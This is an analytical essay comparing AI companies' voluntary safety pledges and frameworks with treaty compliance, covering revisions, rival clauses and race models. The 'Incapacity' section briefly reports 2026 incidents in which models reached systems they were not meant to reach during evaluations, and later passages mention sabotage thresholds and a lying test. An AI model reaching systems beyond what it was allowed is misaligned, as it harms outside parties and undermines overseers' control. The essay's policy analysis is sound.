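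Aviation is a demanding standard for such a young industry, and Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural at this stage. They therefore also compared the companies with one another. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

These scores measure what companies promised, not whether they kept their promises. A company whose framework scores 8 percent could comply with it perfectly. Nor do low scores prove that the frameworks are shallow, because depth depends on what a company would have done without the promise, which a checklist can't measure.

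Little is known about how well AI companies follow their own safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by independent experts, outside checks remain few because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and there are no standardised external audits. Some frameworks also contain little to check. For example, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its danger thresholds to a decision about releasing the model.

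### Vague terms

The managerial school would look for innocent explanations of these misses, beginning with ambiguity. Much of the White House text is ambiguous. For example, the companies committed "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, without specifying how much would be enough. The two researchers who scored the companies agreed in 76 percent of cases, and the team attributed much of the disagreement to the wording.

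In July 2023, "frontier" meant the industry's best models, but for the companies that signed in September, the White House changed it to mean each company's own best model. Even a company that trailed its rivals therefore had to act whenever it improved on its previous model. Wang and colleagues avoided this inconsistency by scoring each company on its flagship model.

Vague terms also let companies claim compliance under their own interpretation. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues credited this as public reporting instead, because they counted only disclosures beyond what the public could see as information sharing. Salesforce cited its bug bounty but did not say that the bounty covered its AI systems.

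But vagueness explains fewer of the low scores than one might expect. The researchers gave companies the benefit of the doubt when the wording was loose, so the vague commitment on risks to society averaged 55 percent, while the more specific ones on model weights and bug bounties averaged 17 and 34 percent. The equally loose commitment on society's greatest challenges was an exception, averaging only 35 percent. And eight signatories missed one of the clearest promises in the field, which was to publish a document by a set date.

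Ambiguity is a weaker excuse for the frameworks than for treaties. A treaty is often vague because many governments had to agree on the wording, but each company writes its own framework. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major steps like pausing development. The researchers acknowledge that this may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain, but the vague wording also benefits the companies that chose it.

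### Incapacity

Some companies had nothing to comply with. Salesforce, Palantir and Scale AI, for instance, promised to protect unreleased model weights, but Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories largely do not develop models. When a promise does not fit a company's business, failing to meet it is little evidence that the company was unwilling or unable to comply.

The incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed in 2026, in which models reached systems they were not meant to reach, are better evidence of incapacity. At least some began with misconfigured evaluations. The companies were testing their models for dangerous abilities, as they had pledged, and the tests themselves caused harm. Cheating brings a gain in the tariff model of the previous section, but it is hard to see what a company would gain from having its model break into a stranger's computers. These cases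 therefore look like the accidents that Chayes and Chayes described.

However, a company with billions in revenue, unlike a developing country that can't afford to count its CFCs, can hire more security engineers, have outsiders inspect a test environment before use, or run fewer tests until it can run them safely. Each of these takes money or time, and during a race losing time may hurt the company more than spending money. The mistake may be honest even though the company chose to accept the conditions that made it likely. Downs made the same point about states.

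One way to tell whether a company is unable or unwilling to keep a pledge is to compare it with a rival of similar size. Stelling and colleagues' comparison helps because it separates practices that need new science from practices that don't. In analysing and evaluating risk, the companies' best practices combined score only 39 percent, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well. In governance, which includes having a senior risk officer and an audit function, the best practices combined score 75 percent, while the median company scores 20 percent. Other industries have had such arrangements for decades and companies can pay for them, so the gap in governance is much stronger evidence of unwillingness than the gap in risk analysis.

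The managerial school's remedy is to offer help, which provides another test, because a party that lacks only the means should accept it. METR has published example frameworks, including one for developers not yet at the frontier, and offers to support companies that want to write their own. Magic, a small company, published a framework, while IBM and Samsung, which are much larger, published something short of one. Lack of means is therefore a poor explanation for not writing a framework, though it is not public whether any of the eight absentees asked for help, and some may think they build nothing dangerous enough to need one.

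The most useful evidence is mostly inside the companies:

- Whether staff asked for more people, computing power or time to keep a pledge, and what management answered.
- Whether the company stopped similar tests after an accident until it had found the cause, or carried on.
- Whether the misses all have the same effect. Honest mistakes should sometimes delay a product and sometimes speed it up, so a long run of mistakes that all favour an earlier launch would be suspicious.

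### Changed circumstances

All the governments that obtained the 2023 and Seoul pledges have since lost power. The British government that co-hosted the Seoul summit lost an election about six weeks later, Joe Biden left office in January 2025, and South Korea's president was removed that April. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the voluntary commitments.

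This turnover can't explain much. The White House scores rest on evidence up to 31 December 2024, so companies were already missing about half the points while Biden was still president. In Britain, the new government continued the Seoul list and added the four later signatories.

The political mood did change. The Paris summit of February 2025 concentrated on the opportunities of AI more than its risks, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute called the future of such voluntary standards an open question as the focus of the summits shifted. But the managerial school uses "changed circumstances" to mean those that make a promise harder to keep or no longer sensible. A host's loss of interest only reduces the consequences of breaking the promise, an explanation that fits the enforcement school.

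### Plain choice

Mistral may be the clearest case of a company that could have published a framework but didn't. It signed the pledge in Seoul, its home country hosted the summit that served as the deadline, and companies with fewer resources met that deadline. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who gave Mistral the lowest score of the nine companies, say its leadership consistently downplays the risks of the most capable models and at times dismisses them. If that is right, Mistral has promised to manage a danger that its leaders mostly don't believe in. The institute campaigns on these risks, so its description may be unsympathetic, but Mistral's failure to publish a framework doesn't depend on the institute's judgement.

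The Chinese signatories may have a different reason. Chinese rules already require providers of public AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before launch, so a company there may think its government is the one it has to satisfy. Zhang and colleagues note that these rules mainly concern content and security and do not target catastrophic risk. Such a company would still have broken its Seoul promise to publish a framework.

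Other companies avoided breaking the pledge by changing it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. A count of breaches would leave out promises that companies withdrew before breaking them.

### What the record fits

Neither school predicts that companies will make modest promises and keep only some of them. The depth critique predicts that companies choosing their own promises will choose easy ones and keep them. The managerial view predicts that they will keep most of their promises and miss the rest because of ambiguity, incapacity or changed circumstances. Those causes explain some of the misses, but not why IBM, Samsung and Mistral failed to publish a document that Magic was able to write.

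The depth critique is partly right. Within the White House commitments, companies did what they already had reason to do, and did much less where the work was costly or brought them no customers. The enforcement school expects this when nobody can punish a breach. But the critique also assumes that parties avoid promises they don't mean to keep, and that assumption does not hold here.

Signing may have been too easy for AI companies to be as careful as states are with treaties. A company could sign the White House commitments without the rounds of official clearance that a treaty needs, faced no penalty for breaking them, and got favourable publicity on the day. If so, the companies that joined later should have done worse, because the pledge already existed and they only had to add their names. They did, and Apple, the last to join, did worst. But the figures also fit Wang and colleagues'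 explanation that the pledge suited the early companies' business better.

Another possible explanation is that companies did more than they disclosed, and that evidence of this will appear later. Nvidia's late framework fits this explanation. But if disclosure were only delayed, it should be rising, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the transparency of major AI models fell in 2025 after improving the year before. Some companies may also have shown a framework to a regulator in private, but that would not keep a promise to publish one.

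The terms may also be deeper than they look. The red-teaming commitment goes beyond ordinary product testing to cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, the control of physical equipment and models that copy themselves. Only two of the sixteen companies showed that they tested for all of these. The weights commitment includes a programme to detect insider threats that matches the protection of a company's most valuable trade secrets. If these promises were demanding, the low scores fit the enforcement school's prediction for deep promises without penalties. The companies would then look more overcommitted than careless.

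To choose between these readings, researchers would need to know what the same companies did before July 2023 and what similar companies did without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether they changed their behaviour at all. For now, the Future of Life Institute's index allows only a rough comparison. Two companies in the index, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, never signed the Seoul commitments. Alibaba Cloud scored almost the same as Z.ai and higher than xAI, both of which signed, and DeepSeek scored higher than Mistral, another signatory. The index covers far more than the Seoul promises and includes only nine companies, but among its lower-ranked companies, signatories did not consistently score higher than non-signatories.

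## Promises that their authors can rewrite

A company that expects to miss a safety promise can break it or change it first. A state that wants to change a treaty needs other states to agree, or it must withdraw publicly. A company can usually rewrite its own safety framework alone.

### How a state gets out of a clause

Under the Vienna Convention, a state has several ways to avoid a treaty term it does not want. It can propose an amendment, which normally binds only the parties that accept it, or withdraw from the treaty. It can also attach a reservation, a declaration that some provision will not apply to it, but only when it joins. The other parties may object to the reservation, which must not defeat the treaty's purpose.

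Bolivia tried all of these to escape one clause. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 obliges its parties to abolish the chewing of coca leaf, an old custom in the Andes. In 2009 Bolivia proposed deleting that obligation, and the United States and others objected. In 2011 it gave notice of withdrawal, and in 2013 it rejoined with a reservation that permits coca chewing on its territory. Objections from a third of the parties would have blocked the reservation, but only fifteen countries objected. The process took about four years, and every other party knew which obligation Bolivia wanted to drop and had a chance to object.

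An AI company can change its pledges in far fewer steps. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change. The board then approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. It does not have to give anyone advance notice, and no rival, customer or government has a vote. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, it put five versions into effect.

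The Seoul commitments limit this freedom in principle, because each signatory promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. A state can't use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, and by the same logic a company can't cancel its Seoul promise by rewriting its framework. But the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds and change its approach over time. A company can therefore loosen its framework and still claim to have kept the joint pledge, and no court or panel has the power to reject that claim.

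### Staying compliant by lowering the standard

A company complies with a pledge when its conduct matches the text, so it can restore compliance by changing either one. Anthropic provides a small example. Its first policy required it to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round three days late, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. A round that would have been almost three months late under the old rule now complies. Anthropic said the short interval had led to rushed, lower-quality testing, which is plausible. It also volunteered the breach, which outsiders would probably never have noticed.

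Other revisions came at more awkward moments. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that handle model weights. It first applied the standard to a model that same month. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that they are more likely to do so by tricking its safeguards than by using a copy stolen by one of a few employees.

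The threshold for automated research is a harder case. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy without the threshold. The new version has one threshold for AI systems in a position to sabotage important work and a much higher one for models that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers. Anthropic's main response to the first is to publish risk assessments. It was already publishing a sabotage report much like the one the old policy would have required once a model crossed the threshold, so it gained less from the change than the dates suggest. Still, an outsider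 can't tell whether Anthropic replaced the threshold because a model was about to cross it.

In the depth critique, states select their commitments when they choose which treaties to write. A company that can revise its promise can keep selecting for as long as the promise lasts, replacing a demanding commitment with an easier one partway through.

Sometimes a company can loosen a pledge by reinterpreting it, without changing the text. Brittney Gallagher's article for The Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes two cases. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had classed as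 highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Treaty parties also argue over wording, but each can act on its own reading, whereas in these cases the company that wrote the clause also decided what it meant.

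### How much changes without notice

When a company revises its framework, it usually publishes some account of the changes, such as a changelog or an announcement. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu measured how many of the changes a reader could learn about from that account alone. He collected 43 versions of frameworks from twelve developers, seven of which had published more than one version. From those seven, he drew twelve pairs of successive versions and traced 710 commitments across them.

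A change counted as material if it altered who must act, what the commitment covers, what triggers it, how strongly it binds, what the company must disclose or what follows from a test result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not. Zhu then sorted the changes by how well the company's account identified them. If a company reports in its changelog that the rules on testing have changed, but not that some tests are now optional, the change counts as identified under the lenient measure but not under the strict one.

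For eight of the twelve pairs, the company published an account of the revision. Those pairs contained 392 material changes, and the accounts did not identify 252 of them (64 percent) on the strict measure and 118 (30 percent) on the lenient one. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of any revision.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Not identified (strict) | Not identified (lenient) |
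|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
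| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Across all twelve pairs, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent place. If we include the 173 commitments that companies added, a little under half of all material changes loosened a commitment. The additions matter because a company that rewrites a whole document may replace an old promise with a new one, which Zhu's method counts as one removal and one addition.

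Companies also disclosed weakened or removed commitments less often than strengthened ones. On the strict measure, their accounts did not identify 70 percent of the weakened or removed commitments, compared with 52 percent of the strengthened ones. The gap was in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs, though in some it was only a couple of percentage points.

One of Google DeepMind's danger thresholds used to be progress in AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The 2025 version dropped the number and the dates and compared progress only with "historical rates", while the company announced that it had sharpened its definitions. In its first framework, OpenAI committed to keep giving outside researchers and governments access. The second framework made outside evaluation discretionary, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned this change.

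Longer accounts were hardly more informative than short ones. The number of separate items in the changelog mattered more, although with eight pairs this is only a tendency. A redline, which is a copy of the document with every edit marked, works best. Anthropic publishes one for most of its revisions, but it didn't for version 3.0, which made more material changes than any other revision in the study.

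The study's main weakness is its coding. Claude, Anthropic's model, coded all 710 commitments first, and Zhu then decided the doubtful cases himself. No other human coded them independently. The later checks also used Claude models, so a product of one of the companies under study did all the checking. Two other Claude models were compared with the final codes on a sample of fifty commitments. On how well the account identified a change, agreement was only about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667. The disagreements were mostly about whether a vague mention was good enough. On the simpler question of whether the account pointed to the change at all, the models matched Zhu 94 percent of the time. The 30 percent figure is therefore more reliable than the 64 percent figure.

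Both figures also depend on how finely one divides the text. If a whole section counts as one unit, the strict rate falls to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20. Zhu had no comparison with other regulated industries, so we don't know whether these rates are unusual. He also makes no claim about motive. The people who write changelogs may just describe the parts they worked on and are proud of. Whatever the reason, an auditor who checks a company only against its current framework unknowingly accepts all the earlier loosening.

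### Anthropic's promise to pause

Before 2026, Anthropic's framework contained the clearest promise to stop that any large developer had made. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk at acceptable levels. It also set out what would happen if a model needed third-level safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place at once:

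- Anthropic would first look for interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or storing its weights on an isolated network.
- If those failed, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights.
- It would pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

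None of these steps depended on what competitors did. But Anthropic had warned from the start that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It had also promised to meet a fourth level of safeguards, meant for more dangerous models, before it had defined what that level required.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that frontier developers make a strong argument that their models will not cause catastrophe, but Anthropic wrote of its recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company now promises to delay a model only if the model could automate or dramatically accelerate top-tier research, and only in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead and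 that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay, but the promise lasts only while it believes it still has that lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them.

In exchange, Anthropic took on new duties. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a roadmap of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments". For its most capable models, an outside reviewer must examine the report if the company withholds important parts of it from the public. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its competitors are just as risky, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

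Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons on the day of release. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end. Governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness. A single company might also be unable to build the higher safeguards, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

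These reasons rested on an argument about competition. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. It also wrote that it could have defined the higher safeguards so that compliance would be easy, but had refused because that would undermine the spirit of the policy. The depth critique predicts this kind of redefinition, and Anthropic deserves some credit for naming it. But dropping a promise also makes a policy shallower, and its main advantage over quiet redefinition is that everyone can see it.

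Gallagher replied that the change was predictable. The policy researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had written in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Gallagher took his account as evidence that a company should not write its own rules and then judge its own performance. She wants an independent body to write the standards, like the bodies that set accounting standards for company reports.

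She and Anthropic both say that the promise failed because it bound Anthropic alone, and both want rules that cover every frontier developer. They disagree about what a company should do until such rules exist.

Anthropic kept its promise to pause from 2023 to 2026, apparently without ever having to pause, and withdrew it when it began to expect that keeping it would be burdensome. The withdrawal is fairly good evidence that the promise had real depth at the higher levels, since a company has little reason to remove a promise that places no burden on it. The enforcement school would add that nobody could have punished a breach.

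### Rival clauses

A rival clause is a term in a company's own framework that lets it relax safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without them. OpenAI added one in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If OpenAI can confirm that another developer has released a system with high or critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, then publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Zhu notes that OpenAI announced the clause in the changelog. Google DeepMind added a looser provision that year, which lets it consider how much risk its model would add beyond competitors' models when making release decisions.

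Trade treaties have something similar. Under the GATT, a state that has cut a tariff may raise it again temporarily if a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry. The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that such escape clauses help states agree on deeper cuts, because governments are less afraid of making promises they may later be unable to keep. They added that using the clauses must carry a penalty, or governments would use them all the time. A state that raises a tariff this way is expected to compensate the exporters it hurts, and otherwise risks retaliation.

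An example with invented numbers shows how the same reasoning might apply to a company. Suppose a strict safeguard costs the company 10 if its only rival also adopts it and 100 if the rival does not, and the company will accept an expected cost of at most 25. If there is a 20 percent chance that the rival does not adopt it, an unconditional promise has an expected cost of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28, so the company refuses. With a rival clause that lets it drop the safeguard whenever the rival has none, the expected cost falls to 8 and the company signs. The clause therefore produces a promise that binds the company 80 percent of the time instead of no promise.

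The result depends on the number of rivals. If there are eight, each with an independent 20 percent chance of going ahead, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, so the promise is suspended most of the time. Rival clauses can let two or three cautious companies make deeper promises, but they remove most of a promise's force when there are many competitors.

OpenAI's clause also lacks some of the limits placed on trade escapes. Other states can challenge the use of a trade escape before a panel, but OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions of its clause hold. Trade escapes expire, and OpenAI set no end date. To use the clause, OpenAI has to make a public admission, which may hurt but is a small penalty next to compensating injured exporters. The clause also commits OpenAI only to being more protective than the competitor, which is a low bar if the competitor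 has almost no safeguards, however dangerous the model.

Even so, OpenAI's clause is closer to an escape clause than what Anthropic adopted in version 3.0, because OpenAI's safeguards stay in place until it has confirmed that a competitor lacks them. Anthropic promises to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often know too little about them to be sure, so when the facts are unclear, OpenAI is still bound and Anthropic is not. Anthropic later added that it remained free to pause in other cases and "would strongly consider" doing so, but a company always has that freedom.

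Anthropic's arrangement most closely resembles a treaty that takes effect only after particular states have joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, several of which have never ratified it, so it has not entered into force. Most states have refrained from nuclear tests anyway, so a conditional promise can still have value. But an AI developer that skips a safeguard may quickly gain customers, an incentive that states considering a nuclear test don't have.

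### Revisions that the managerial school can defend

The managerial school would object to treating every revision as an escape from the pledge. A safety standard for a technology that changes this fast will be wrong somewhere, and a company that followed an outdated rule would comply without making anyone safer. According to Gallagher, Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argues that policymakers can't define good standards quickly enough and that the people who build the technology should lead.

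A treaty can allow its terms to change without allowing any party to change them alone. Under the Montreal Protocol, scientific panels report at least every four years, and the parties can then change the limits on chemicals that the protocol already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority decides, and the new limits bind all parties, including those that voted against them.

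A company has no treaty partners, so outsiders have to judge the revision itself. One useful test is whether the reason for a change would still hold if the company had no competitors. Anthropic's May 2026 change to its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons passes, because the company redefined the threshold to describe the feared scenario better. The longer testing interval probably passes too. Google DeepMind's decision to drop its "2x" figure might also pass if nobody could measure the rate, but announcing that change as a sharpening is harder to defend.

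Anthropic's decision to end its promise to pause fails this test, since its main argument was about competitors. The managerial school accepts changed circumstances as an innocent reason for not complying, and the political climate had changed. International law is stricter. The Vienna Convention lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it, and Anthropic had foreseen this one, having warned in earlier versions of its policy that it might drop commitments its competitors didn't share. A better defence is that the new policy asks for less but is more likely to be kept. That may well be true, but a shallow treaty is also easier to keep because it asks for less.

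A company could loosen its rules more often than it tightens them and still be learning honestly. Cautious people who write the first rules for a danger they don't yet understand may set them too strictly, and then most corrections would loosen them. Silence about a change is harder to explain as learning, because a company that has learned something has every reason to say what it was. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and its direction, which California and European Union rules on publishing revisions do not require. A company with good reasons for its changes would lose very little by listing them.

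## Whether rival companies can hold each other to a pledge

A full list of changes would show outsiders when a company has loosened its pledge, but someone would still have to penalize it. Between states, the basic penalty is retaliation. AI companies could also threaten to retaliate against each other, and OpenAI's rival clause already comes close to such a threat.

### What retaliation would mean for safeguards

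Suppose two companies have each promised not to release any model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon until its safeguards work. If one company releases such a model early, the other can retaliate by releasing its own without working safeguards, which ends the first company's advantage as the only seller.

Retaliatory tariffs also hurt bystanders, such as shoppers who pay more for imports, but a state can choose which goods to tax and lift the tariff later. A company that retaliates by dropping its safeguards endangers people anywhere, and nobody can undo an attack carried out with its model. If two companies' safeguards protect the public equally, one company's breach removes half the protection and the other's retaliation removes the rest. The retaliating company also puts itself at risk, since a disaster caused by either model could bring lawsuits and harsh regulation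 on both companies.

Dropping safeguards saves a company money, so its rival has good reason to believe a threat to drop them in retaliation. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is punishing a rival or using retaliation as an excuse to drop safeguards it already wanted to drop.

The threat of retaliation also works only if the violator benefits from the other company's promise. A company gains a good deal when its rival delays a launch. It gains almost nothing when its rival labels AI-generated images or rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, so it would hardly care if the rival stopped. Most of the White House commitments of 2023 are closer to the labelling promise, so the companies probably could not have enforced them through retaliation even if they had wanted to.

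Companies could look for punishments that don't harm the public, such as expelling the violator from an industry body, refusing to run joint tests with it, or publicly accusing it of breaking the pledge. Expulsion could backfire if the violator then stopped receiving warnings about dangers, and a joint decision to shun a competitor may be illegal. An accusation hurts the violator only if customers, investors or regulators act on it.

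### Who could notice a breach

Rivals can see some breaches for themselves. They can read a published framework, or buy access to a released model and test its safeguards. They can't see whether a competitor guards its model weights properly, how thoroughly it tested for biological risks, or whether it paused training when it said it would. They may not even know a model exists if the company uses it only internally.

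The people who know whether a company is keeping its pledge are mostly its employees. They sometimes move to a competitor, but confidentiality agreements limit what they can tell it. Outside evaluators whom the company has let in are the next best placed to know. Rivals could therefore miss a breach of the most important promises for months, while the violator benefits from their restraint.

### A worked example

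A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much the delay matters. It adapts the logic of Downs and colleagues' tariff model.

Two companies make the same pledge, of depth d. Keeping it costs each company C·d² per period, so each added unit of depth costs more than the last. Each company also gains B·d per period while its rival keeps the pledge, for instance because it faces less pressure to rush. If one company secretly breaks the pledge, the other notices after k periods, and cooperation then ends for good.

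- A company that keeps the pledge gains B·d − C·d² in every period. With discount factor δ, the whole stream is worth (B·d − C·d²) / (1 − δ).
- A company that breaks it gains B·d at no cost for k periods and nothing afterwards, which is worth B·d × (1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ).
- Keeping the pledge is at least as good if B·d − C·d² ≥ B·d × (1 − δᵏ), which simplifies to d ≤ δᵏ × B/C.

The factor δᵏ is the weight a company gives today to the moment when its rival catches it. The lower this weight, the shallower the pledge has to be. The best depth for both companies is B/(2C), which maximizes B·d − C·d².

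If B and C both equal 1, the best depth is 0.50. When δ is 0.95 and a breach is discovered after one period, the companies can sustain any depth up to 0.95, far more than they want. If a company has only a 0.8 chance of still competing next period, its δ falls to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. If a breach also goes undetected for four periods, the limit falls to 0.76⁴, or about 0.33, so the companies cannot sustain the best depth.

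| Deepest pledge that holds | Breach seen after 1 period | Breach seen after 4 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Secure companies (δ = 0.95) | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Insecure companies (δ = 0.76) | 0.76 | 0.33 |

In this example, the pledge fails when an uncertain future is combined with slow detection, but not because of either alone. The limit stays at or above 0.50 for detection delays of up to 13 periods if the companies are secure, but only up to two if they are insecure. The calculation also assumes that the rival will stay. If each company has a 0.8 chance of surviving and the pledge lapses when either drops out, δ is about 0.61 and the limit after four periods is only 0.14.

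The companies would have little reason to object to the drop in depth from 0.50 to 0.33. It would make the pledge a third shallower but cut each company's gain by only about a ninth, from 0.25 to 0.22 per period. The model leaves out the preferences of the public, who may want a deeper pledge than either company does.

Insecure companies can't threaten a harsher punishment in this model, because cooperation already never resumes after a breach is caught. But if they caught a breach after one period instead of four, the limit would rise from 0.33 to 0.76.

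### Two models of restraint

Economists published two more elaborate models of AI companies in the autumn of 2026, with results that seem to conflict. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without government help. Each company chooses its speed at every moment, from a pause to an all-out race. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable company stays level with safety research. If it gets ahead, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits, and the risk doesn't fall as the gap widens.

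The two companies can race forever, or they can pace, which means advancing only as fast as safety research does. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure this with an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would give racing the same value as the real, changing risk does. α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit.

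- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing can't last, because either company would do better by racing.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, meaning that neither company gains by switching while the other carries on.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but all-out racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

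In the middle range, both companies would usually be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls within it. If a company with a small lead slows until its rival catches up and then races again, it earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout. In this range, a public pledge could help even without a formal penalty, by persuading each company that the other will hold back.

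Fudenberg and Koh also study retaliation in which both companies pace, but if either stops, both race forever. Provided the risk never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat sustains pacing if and only if each company earns at least as much when both pace as when both race.

Hidden progress weakens the threat. If companies see a rival's model only after a delay, a cheat can build a lead that it keeps after the rival responds. In the middle range, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough. With a constant risk of 0.9 and the other values from their example, their formula gives a longest tolerable delay of about 0.61 in the model's units of time, which have no fixed length in months. At a risk of 0.6, the longest tolerable delay is about 0.09, roughly a seventh as long, so companies that think the danger is moderate need to watch each other much more closely.

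Gan (2026) is more pessimistic in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models a race among three companies. The race runs from when AI automates software engineering for machine learning to when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each company devotes a fixed share of its computing power to making its AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake.

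Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a company accepts it. If one rule bound all three companies, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would be enough, because it would just offset the loss from waiting. A company in a race requires 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which raises the threshold to 0.75 points, and the chance of taking the prize from its rivals adds the other 7.5.

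In the main scenario, racing companies use half their computing power for capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would use 0.06 percent, almost a halt, and finish in 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. A voluntary pledge to follow that rule would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again. If one company kept the pledge anyway, its rivals would cut the share they use for capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall by 18 percentage points to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under a binding rule.

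These figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. He then set how strongly the prize attracts companies so that racing companies would choose a 50 percent research share. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, so the rule still helps but there is less to gain.

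| | Fudenberg and Koh | Gan |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Two | Three in the main scenario |
| What each chooses | Its speed, at every moment | One research share for the whole race |
| Response to a rival that speeds up | Possible, after a delay if progress is hidden | Impossible |
| Reward for being ahead | Higher profits while the lead lasts | Better odds of winning one prize |
| End of the race | None, unless disaster strikes | When AI surpasses experts in every field |
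| Does restraint hold? | Not if danger is low; possibly if it is higher and rivals notice breaches quickly | No, unless a rule binds everyone or all companies publish their findings at once |

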